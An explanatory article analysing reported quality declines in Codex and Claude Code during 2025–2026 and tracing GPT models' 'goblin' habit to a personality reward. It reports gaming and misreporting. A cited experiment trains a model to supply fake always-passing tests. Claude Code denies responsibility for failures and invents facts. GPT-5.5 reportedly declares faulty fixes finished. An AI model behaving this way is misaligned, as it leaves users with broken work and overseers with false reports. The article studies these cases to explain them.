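Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly weaker results on some older machines, and the predictions of user behaviour provided some support for this finding. OpenAI stopped using those machines but did not say how much weaker the results were or how many requests the machines had handled.

Another problem was compaction, a feature of the harness for long sessions. When a conversation almost fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarise it, clears the conversation and starts again from the summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, for example, only 59% would remain after five. Tibo and the team also noticed that a growing share of sessions used compaction, so the average user could have got worse results even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The team changed the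 feature to avoid summarising summaries, and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

The most striking symptom came from a bug in constrained sampling, which forces a model's output into a set format. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break the format, and the sampler chooses among the rest. Suppose the format allows only a comma or a closing bracket, and the model gives them probabilities of 6% and 2%. The software rescales these to 75% and 25%, and the model has to write one or the other.

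OpenAI's bug led to sequences of tokens that were "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the ones the model had seen in training. The team did not explain how. The bug may have split text into tokens in an unusual way. The same words can often be split into different tokens, and an unusual split looks normal on the screen. But the model has to continue from an unfamiliar list of numbers, which can make its predictions less reliable.

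As a result, some answers changed language mid-sentence. In the team's example, Codex begins explaining in English where a program uses a certain function, then continues sensibly in Korean, with advice on what to change if the developer removes the function. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers that August were unrelated to the text around them. In Codex, the bug probably made a change of language more likely, and the model then continued its explanation as it normally would.

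The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it could not explain a general decline. Still, a programmer who ran 100 sessions could have had up to a 22% chance of seeing it.

Some complaints were about the model's own behavior. When a task timed out, GPT-5-Codex sometimes retried it with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI had designed the model to be very persistent, but this way of persisting was inefficient. The company planned to make its models better at handling slow programs.

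### What it ruled out

The team also tested several explanations that turned out to be wrong or too small to matter.

| Suspected cause | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of the command-line program | Tested every version from 0.40 on | No decline; version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens for equal results |
| Changes to Codex's instructions | Tested the changes from the previous two months | No contribution |
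| Web search | Ran tests with it switched on | No contribution |
| The API | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens sent to the model over several months | Two extra line breaks around the list of tools, with no effect on performance |
| Codex working in the wrong folder | Checked how often this happened | No change |
| Slow servers | Analysed delays throughout the system | Some requests took an extra 0.05 seconds because of login checks |

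Tibo and the team found no "conclusive large issue" behind a steady decline in Codex. They blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in how people used it, such as more frequent compaction and more complicated setups.

### The missing environment settings

The fault the team missed was on users' own computers. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer John Zachary Fitch traces it to a security routine that OpenAI added to the command-line program on 30 September 2025 and released the next day in version 0.43.

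A coding agent constantly runs other programs, for instance to test code it has just written. A program normally inherits settings, called environment variables, from the program that started it. Some of these settings give the locations of libraries, which are files of ready-made code that many programs share. Attackers can misuse those location settings to make a program load malicious code, so OpenAI's routine deleted them every time Codex started. As a result, the programs that Codex ran did not inherit them.

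On many computers this made no difference, because programs could find their libraries without the settings. On others, a program loaded a slower library or ran its calculations on the ordinary processor instead of the GPU. The program usually gave no error message, and its results could be correct, so the user noticed only that Codex was slow. Fitch timed one calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the settings missing, 11.3 times as long as the 0.239 seconds it took with them restored. He says that some GPU work was 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no timings for it.

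Fitch exposed the fault by running a one-line program that printed the settings, first in an ordinary terminal and then through Codex. The settings appeared in the terminal but were blank in Codex. OpenAI publishes the code of the command-line program, so he could then find the exact change responsible. Claude's users could not do this when a fault was on Anthropic's servers.

He reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI removed the routine from the command-line program the next day. In the release notes for version 0.80, OpenAI acknowledged slowdowns of "10x+" and thanked him for his investigation. In the note accompanying the fix, OpenAI also cited an earlier user report of the same kind and explained that it had added the routine because it seemed prudent, not in response to a known security problem.

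In December 2025, an OpenAI engineer had fixed a different fault in the same routine, one that made Codex crash if a setting contained characters in an unexpected encoding. The crash occurred in the version that customers used but not in the developers' test version, where the routine was switched off. The engineer corrected how the routine read the settings, but it continued to delete them.

The October investigation had tested versions of the program from before and after the change. Those tests probably missed the fault because they ran on computers that did not need the deleted settings, or because they checked whether the code was correct, not how long it took to run. Neither OpenAI's records of server delays nor tracing a complaint to a particular chip in a data centre would have revealed the fault, because the lost time was on the customer's machine.

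One of the October findings may have been a symptom of the fault. The team had seen the model retry tasks with longer time limits and attributed this to its persistence. Longer limits would also make sense if a program that usually took 20 seconds suddenly needed almost four minutes. There is no evidence that the fault affected the sessions the team examined, but the two explanations are compatible.

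OpenAI's main search took about a week and found several causes, so Fitch exaggerates when he writes that the company investigated "for weeks" without finding a root cause. The fault he describes also cannot explain the first complaints, which began about two weeks before version 0.43 came out. It slowed programs down for a minority of users, whereas many complaints were about bad code.

OpenAI's conclusion therefore remained literally true after January, because no single fault explained a general decline. But many readers would take "no conclusive large issue" to mean that nobody had a serious problem, when some people had an extremely serious one. A company looking for the cause of an average decline can easily miss a fault that ruins the product for a small group with unusual computers. Those users will then read that the company found no large issue, and may reasonably but wrongly blame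 the model or their own work.

### GPT-5.5 in May 2026

In February 2026, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different (*Ask HN*, 2026). The user turned on detailed logs and found within hours, without having to test the answers, that GPT-5.2 was responding instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex they had been using. The switch was apparently connected with OpenAI's checks for hacking, since the user complained that it had happened again even after verification on the company's page for security work.

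The next large wave of complaints was much harder to assess. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and by mid-May some people said it was performing worse in Codex. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, shows that the company began investigating on 15 May at 16:11 UTC. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team and the "Tibo" of the October account, wrote that there was nothing conclusive yet and that "systems are healthy". Altman (2026) praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when the explanation was that users had got used to "the current level of magic" and wanted more.

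This time the team did find possible causes. According to the status notices, OpenAI applied a remedy by 00:35 UTC on 16 May, less than eight and a half hours after the first notice, and the service had fully recovered a day later. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes Sottiaux's next post, in which he said the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" the model's reduced capability in Codex over roughly the previous 48 hours. His earlier statement that systems were healthy was probably an honest reading of the monitoring, which can show servers responding normally even when the answers are poor.

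Sottiaux also promised to reset everyone's usage limits. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) interprets this as compensation for the allowance users had wasted on the faulty service.

OpenAI did not say what the two issues were, and no postmortem followed. A fault on the servers that handle Codex requests, a bad line in the system prompt or a bug in the harness would each have reduced quality "in Codex", so the fact that Sottiaux mentioned only Codex does not support Editor J's inference that the model and the servers running it were sound. Beyond that, outsiders can say only that the quick recovery makes a change to the weights unlikely, unless OpenAI had switched to a different version of the model and then switched back.

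A new wave of complaints followed on 22 May, according to aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* (2026). OpenAI added to the suspicion that day by removing ChatGPT Pro's deepest reasoning option without an announcement. A user in the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* said that the model had stopped following instructions and declared faulty fixes finished, but admitted to having no solid evidence. Someone replied asking users to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send OpenAI the session number, but gave no cause. Some of these users may have run into another fault, while others may have just seen more of the model's usual mistakes that week.

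### Reasoning that stopped at 516 tokens

In late June 2026 a developer known as vguptaa45 published more specific evidence. Models such as GPT-5.5 produce reasoning tokens, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes as internal tokens that help the model plan and solve harder problems before it responds. Codex records how many the model uses. The developer examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and found 3,363 that had used exactly 516 reasoning tokens.

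*GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* gives the rate of such cases as 44.0% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4, 0.34% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex. The combined rate for all models other than GPT-5.5 was 1.3%. These rates must be shares of some group smaller than all responses, perhaps only those with fairly long reasoning, because 1.3% of all 390,195 responses would be more than 5,000 cases, and there were only 3,363 in total. The 44.0% therefore does not mean that GPT-5.5 cut short nearly half of its answers.

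The rate rose from 4.25% in April to 53.3% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. The rise may reflect the developer's move to GPT-5.5, which came out in late April, rather than a worsening fault.

A user of the forum Hacker News then put the same hard problem to the model ten times. In four runs the reasoning stopped at exactly 516 tokens, and all four answers were wrong. In the other six it continued for 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and all six answers were right. If the length of the reasoning had no effect on the result, a perfect split would happen by chance only once in 210 times. Ten runs of one problem can't show how often this happens on other problems, but they suggest that stopping early made the answers worse.

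Responses also clustered at 1,034 and 1,552 tokens. Users pointed out that all three numbers are just above multiples of 512, a common size for blocks of data in computing. They are also exactly 518 apart. Such regular steps would be unlikely if the reasoning ended because the model had finished. Many users concluded that OpenAI's software was estimating each task's difficulty and cutting off the reasoning at a fixed budget.

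The clustering could come from a program that sets the reasoning budget, which would make it a deliberate setting or a bug outside the weights. It could also be a learned quirk, if OpenAI trained the model with budgets in steps of this size and the model learned to stop at those points. A popular workaround, adding "THIS IS HARD" to the request, fits both explanations, since the words could affect either the budget the program sets or when the model stops. The developer who reported the clustering did not claim to have proved that OpenAI was cutting the reasoning short. As of 9 July 2026, OpenAI had not published a conclusion about the cause.

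## Claude Code's decline, March and April 2026

Two Claude Code users published an analysis of their own logs almost three months before a Codex user counted reasoning tokens, and theirs was much larger. According to the analysis, Claude Code had largely stopped reading code before changing it. Anthropic first replied that product settings explained most of the problem. In a postmortem published on 23 April 2026, it blamed three changes to the software around the model. These changes can explain many complaints from March and April, but the decline in the logs began in February.

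### What the logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed the analysis as a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub on 2 April. According to VentureBeat (2026), she wrote that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The logs belonged to her collaborator Ben Vanik, who published the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The logs cover 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April and include 234,760 tool calls, which are steps where an agent reads a file, edits a file or runs a program.

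| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| "Oh wait" and similar reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it makes recognisable mistakes. For example, Claude would insert new code between a function and the comment describing it.

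The report also estimated how much Claude reasoned before acting. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a signature, a string of characters that grows with the length of the reasoning. In the 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both the signature and the text, their lengths had a nearly perfect correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month, a fall of 67%. In early March Claude Code also began to hide the text of the reasoning, so users could no longer see how short it was. A popular post on X then presented the 67% as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become, although the figure measures only the length of the reasoning.

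Some of the report's other figures are weak. Claude wrote the report, and although its counts of reads and edits are mechanical, the claim that shorter reasoning caused the mistakes is Claude's interpretation. The most quoted figure came from a script that stopped Claude from giving up early or denying responsibility for a failure. The script did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik apparently wrote it in response to incidents in March, so the lack of earlier interventions means little. The report also records six occasions before 8 March on which he had to correct Claude for denying responsibility for a failure.

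The report says that API requests rose 80-fold from February to March while Vanik typed about the same number of prompts each month. But it lists only 1,498 requests for February's 5,608 prompts. Each prompt normally produces at least one request, so the February log must be incomplete, and the real increase was smaller.

Vanik also found that the amount of reasoning varied much more by time of day after 8 March, and suggested that Anthropic was rationing it when demand was high. The signatures in the best hour were 8.8 times as long as those in the worst, up from 2.6 times before that date. But the increase depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, and without them the ratio is still about 2.6.

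Vanik's work had also changed. In February he ran up to three sessions at once on two parts of one project, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, but the expansion began in early March, after most of the fall in reading, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. Claude's behaviour had probably changed for this user, whatever the reason.

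### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on 6 April. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much Claude reasoned. He thought two other changes were relevant. Since 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. Users could raise it again.

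*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's history of the affair, says that Cherny then closed the report as "completed". Laurenzo objected that no combination of effort settings had fixed the problem in her team's tests, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, as saying that Claude was "extremely sloppy" even at maximum effort.

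Cherny changed his view within the day, after examining five sessions from a user who was already on high effort. The turns in which Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, were exactly those in which it had not reasoned at all. Its answers were correct when it had reasoned at length. He concluded that adaptive thinking sometimes allotted too little reasoning, and said his team was investigating with the people responsible for the model.

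When asked, Cherny said he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. He presumably did not yet know about a bug that Anthropic had introduced on 26 March and would fix four days after his reply.

### The three changes

Anthropic gives these dates in the postmortem:

| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered from high to medium | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
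| 26 March | Old reasoning discarded after a break, with a bug that repeated this on every turn | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April | Instruction to write less | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on the default.

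On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to curb the wordiness that Opus 4.7 had acquired in training. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

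Anthropic does not explain why a word limit would make code worse. The notes between tool calls may help the model as well as the reader, because they become part of the text it works from. A model limited to 25 words between calls has less room to record a plan.

### The caching bug, turn by turn

With each request, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of this text in a prompt cache and process only what is new. They delete the copy when a session has been inactive for a while, so the first request after a long break is slow and expensive.

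On 26 March Anthropic tried to make that request cheaper by discarding old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code should have done this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to speed up a slow program, and that each turn produces one block of reasoning.

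| Turn after lunch | What Claude works out | Reasoning it should have from earlier turns after lunch | Reasoning it has with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search function is slow, but the payroll program also uses it, so it must stay as it is | None | None |
| 2 | Saving old search results would avoid most of the delay | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
| 3 | A test fails because a saved result is out of date | Turns 1 and 2 | Turn 2 |
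| 4 | Changing the search function would make the test pass | Turns 1, 2 and 3 | Turn 3 |

On turn 4 Claude changes the search function and breaks the payroll program. Its messages and tool results are still in the conversation, so it can see that it earlier added saved results and left the function alone, but it can't see why unless it gave the reason in a reply. To the programmer, Claude seems to have forgotten a decision it made ten minutes earlier. Claude might instead reread the same files and come to the same conclusion again, which would look like pointless repetition.

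The effect was worse if the user sent a message while Claude was still using a tool. Claude Code treated the message as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout. In a session without a long break, it would have kept its reasoning and probably left the search function alone. A user who started a new session would also have avoided the bug, at least until the next long break.

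The bug also wasted money. A cached copy can be reused only up to the point where a new request differs from it, so when the bug removed reasoning from the middle of a conversation, the servers had to process everything after that point again. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, while storing new text costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. Reprocessing text therefore cost at least 12.5 times as much as reading it from the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

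Another possible cause, which the postmortem does not mention, is that on 6 March Anthropic shortened the life of many cached copies from an hour to five minutes. A user discovered the change from the records of nearly 120,000 API calls. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed it but said it was deliberate, because keeping a copy for an hour costs more and pays off only if Claude Code uses it often enough.

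### Why Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the bug

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a break of more than an hour, which an automated test is unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One tested message queuing and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the version that customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

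If the display change had the same effect on customers' computers, most command-line sessions may have been safe. Anthropic does not say how many people the bug affected.

Anthropic afterwards ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, as OpenAI's staff had done during the Codex investigation six months earlier.

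Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", which annoyed people who use them all the time. In a note on the company's postmortem, Willison counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Other users described giving Claude a task, going for coffee and returning over an hour later.

Cherny replied to this objection in the Hacker News discussion that mfiguiere started. He explained that in a normal conversation every message except the latest comes from the cache, but that after a long break none of them do. One commenter tested this by reopening a conversation of 950,000 tokens, close to the maximum, after about a day. On one of Anthropic's more expensive plans, this used 5% of the session allowance and 1% of the weekly allowance. Some users would surely have preferred to use that much of their allowance and keep Claude's reasoning.

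### The February decline

Laurenzo's title blamed "the Feb updates", but the earliest change in the postmortem dates from 4 March. Vanik's weekly figures show how much this matters:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

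About three-quarters of the total fall had happened by the week of 16 February. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the period with the length instruction. Of the three changes, only the lower effort could have affected most of March, and Laurenzo said raising the effort had not helped. The postmortem therefore explains little of the best-known evidence for the decline. Anthropic writes that it began investigating reports in early March, and it does not discuss any earlier decline.

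Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. It arrived on 9 February, and reading fell sharply the following week. Cherny had also found turns in which Claude did not reason at all. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions a user who switched adaptive thinking off and saw no invented facts in the next 20 hours, but used 30% to 40% more tokens. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Cherny saw. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking or what became of the investigation Cherny had announced.

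If adaptive thinking was responsible, the cause may have been at least partly in the model's weights. The model controls how long it reasons, so a tendency to skip reasoning on problems that look easy could be a learned quirk, or it could come from the instructions or settings that Anthropic sends with each request. Outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart using Vanik's logs.

Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so the sessions at the end of January must have run on an earlier model. The report does not separate its results by model, so some of the difference between the "good" period and the rest may be due to the change of model.

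A few people noticed similar behaviour outside Claude Code, where none of the three changes applied. In StanAngeloff's Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, one user said that Opus 4.6 had increasingly proposed a useless "simplest fix" in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Another reported a decline in a custom assistant on Telegram. These are only anecdotes, but if they are accurate, Claude Code's harness cannot be the whole explanation, and Willison was too quick to conclude that the models "were not to blame".

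### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

This sentence from the postmortem is hard to reconcile with the effort change. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level after its tests had shown that the results would be slightly less intelligent. The statement is true if "our models" means the weights, or if trading some quality for speed does not count as degrading. A subscriber who paid for the same product in February and March could reasonably interpret it differently.

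Cherny said that Anthropic had disclosed the change in the changelog and in a message that users saw when they opened Claude Code. Users of the command-line program could restore high effort with one command. But Nolan reports that Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the default.

It is also unclear when everyone got the old setting back. Anthropic gives the date as 7 April. The list of changes for that day, as VentureBeat describes it, mentions Team, Enterprise and API customers and those who use Claude through other companies' clouds, but not individual subscribers, who may have waited longer.

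Many users believed that Anthropic had really made the changes to save computing power. The company was short of it. On 26 March, the day it introduced the caching bug, it announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said that savings elsewhere had offset part of the effect. The caching change may have been one of those savings, but he did not say so, nor did Anthropic in its postmortem. On 11 April Shihipar denied that Anthropic degraded its models to serve demand. After the postmortem, the company told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, and maintained that the faults had specific technical causes.

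Both accounts could be true. Less reasoning makes answers faster and also uses less computing power, so a company short of computing power has an extra reason to prefer a change it can honestly justify by speed.

In the comments on Anthropic's postmortem, one user asked why the company had not fixed the display that made Claude Code look frozen. Another pointed out that two of the three problems were decisions, and that no code review would stop a company from making bad ones. A third asked why the quality checks Anthropic promised after the August 2025 bugs had not caught the new ones. This was probably in part because those checks monitored the servers that run the models, while the new faults were in Claude Code. Some commenters found the postmortem clear and honest.

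The delay caused more anger than the faults did. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several customers who felt "gaslit" after hearing for weeks that the problem lay in their settings or expectations. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April, but this did little for subscribers whose limits were about to reset anyway.

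### What the daily benchmarks could detect

Some users offered benchmark results as proof of the decline. On 12 April the makers of the BridgeBench test announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called the model "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

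Daily tests of Claude Code by Marginlab, an independent group that started them because of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, should have provided better evidence. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, by qwesr123, quotes the group's statement that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code. When StanAngeloff checked the tracker on 6 April, it showed performance as "Nominal", even though the lower effort and the caching bug were both in place for many users.

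This rules out a collapse on ordinary programming tasks, but not a modest decline. Marginlab runs 50 tasks a day. If Claude normally passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, chance alone will usually keep the day's result within this distance of *p*:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a pass rate of 54% and 50 tasks, that is 13.8 percentage points, which matches the single-day threshold in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The tracker's threshold is 4.8 points for a week's results and 2.3 for a month's. The length instruction lasted only four days, so a 3% loss would have been too small to detect. The lower effort lasted about a month, but Anthropic had found its effect slight.

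The 54% figure comes from Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, which followed the same benchmark. He gives it as the typical pass rate in the first two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out, and 65% as the equivalent for Opus 4.7. The 65% figure covers the days when the length instruction was active, so any harm the instruction did was much smaller than the gain from the new model. Brown sells access to competing models, so he has a commercial interest in showing that quality drifts. The fall he reports came after Opus 4.7 had held steady for a month, too late to be part of this episode.

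Since the benchmarks showed no large drop, some observers suggested that users had got used to the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes this theory, which Altman raised about Codex a month later. Random variation between runs could also make the model seem worse. One user had Claude plan the same small app four times with the same settings and got two excellent plans and two terrible ones. Both effects are probably real, but neither would make an agent stop reading files before it edits them.

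These benchmarks would almost certainly have missed the caching bug, however many tasks they ran. The bug began only after a session had been idle for an hour, and a benchmark normally gives the agent a new task and lets it work without interruption. To detect the bug, Marginlab would have had to start a task, leave the session idle for more than an hour and then ask Claude to continue.

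## Goblins in OpenAI's models, a habit that training did cause

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, and that training had changed the models' weights. Users could easily have mistaken the habit for a glitch like the one that made Claude Code forgetful.

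### The creatures and the rule against them

By March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the habit was easy to notice. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 reported seeing the words in more than half of their ChatGPT conversations. One answer warned that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast", and another introduced a point with "But here's the important goblin". Some users had been noticing such creatures for at least a year, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

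In late April, readers of Codex's published code found an odd rule in the system prompt for GPT-5.5. The rule, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, told the model never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the request. It appeared twice in the prompt, which was more than 3,500 words long.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew why. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether these were canary words, which a company plants in a prompt to detect attacks, but suggested that canary words would be more random. Other people suspected a publicity stunt. Then Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his GPT-5.5 agents' messages and found that one agent had written "goblin" several times in a day, roughly where a person might say "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was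 "one of the reasons" for the rule.

### How a reward can teach the wrong thing

OpenAI explained the rest on 29 April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It said it had first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

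A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which found that most mentions of goblins came from a small group of users. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had merely picked up an internet fashion.

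The prompt alone could not explain why goblins became more common with each model, so OpenAI examined the reward signals it had used in training. A reward signal is a score for an answer. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an ordinary program. A developer may use several signals at once, such as one for correctness and another for style.

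The score usually applies to the whole answer. If a witty explanation of tax law earns a high score and happens to contain a goblin, training can make the goblin more likely along with the wit. A slight preference can also build up over many rounds. In a simplified model, each round multiplies the odds of a goblin by the same factor *f*, so that the probability *p* after *n* rounds follows from

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,f^{\,n}$$

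Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a goblin at first, and each round raises the odds by 5%. After 100 rounds, 11.6% of answers would contain one.

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure measures how consistent the preference was, and OpenAI did not publish how strong it was. The answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the words themselves may not have caused the higher scores.

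OpenAI does not say whether people or software did the grading. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist quoted in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), thinks human feedback was probably responsible. He says OpenAI may have had a rich idea of what "nerdy" meant, while the model "might optimize for it in a very narrow way". The origin of the first goblins is also unclear, since this kind of reward can only strengthen something the model already writes occasionally.

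### From one personality to the others

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. If they had gone from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt, for example, they would have gone from about 0.1% to 1% without it. This could happen because the same weights produce every answer, whatever the prompt.

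The habit could then pass into later training. Developers often use a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Answers that had scored well under the Nerdy reward mentioned goblins more often than usual, so a model that imitated them would also mention goblins more often, and its answers could become examples for further training. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

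This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not report the most direct test, retraining the model without the reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did a related experiment with small open models. They trained the models on examples that mentioned goblins, either with no system prompt or with a persona prompt, and then counted mentions of goblins under various prompts. One persona in the study was based on the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt.

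| Training | Answers with goblins under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned only under a persona prompt did not spread beyond it. But once a model had the habit without any prompt, more training under the persona raised the rate outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. In OpenAI's loop, the fine-tuning data could similarly have made goblins part of the model's ordinary style, and the Nerdy reward could then have strengthened the habit everywhere.

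Rewards may also spread a habit without such a loop. In another of the paper's experiments, a model was trained with a prompt describing an expert programmer. It received the same reward for solving a programming problem as for supplying a fake test that always passed. After training, it gave a wrong solution with a fake test 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat.

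Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions in ChatGPT rose by 3,881.4% in the Nerdy personality, to almost 40 times their earlier level. They rose by 737.3% in Quirky and 452.9% in Cynical, but hardly changed in Professional and Efficient. The prompts for the last two probably discouraged colourful metaphors of any kind, in which case the low figures are weak evidence of what the model had learned.

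### Why a server fault does not fit

Mentions of goblins increased over about six months as OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each with new weights. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, by contrast, appeared in three models on the same day and stopped when Anthropic reversed a setting.

The habit also outlasted the prompt that had encouraged it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins promptly became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But the system prompt was not the whole cause, because GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

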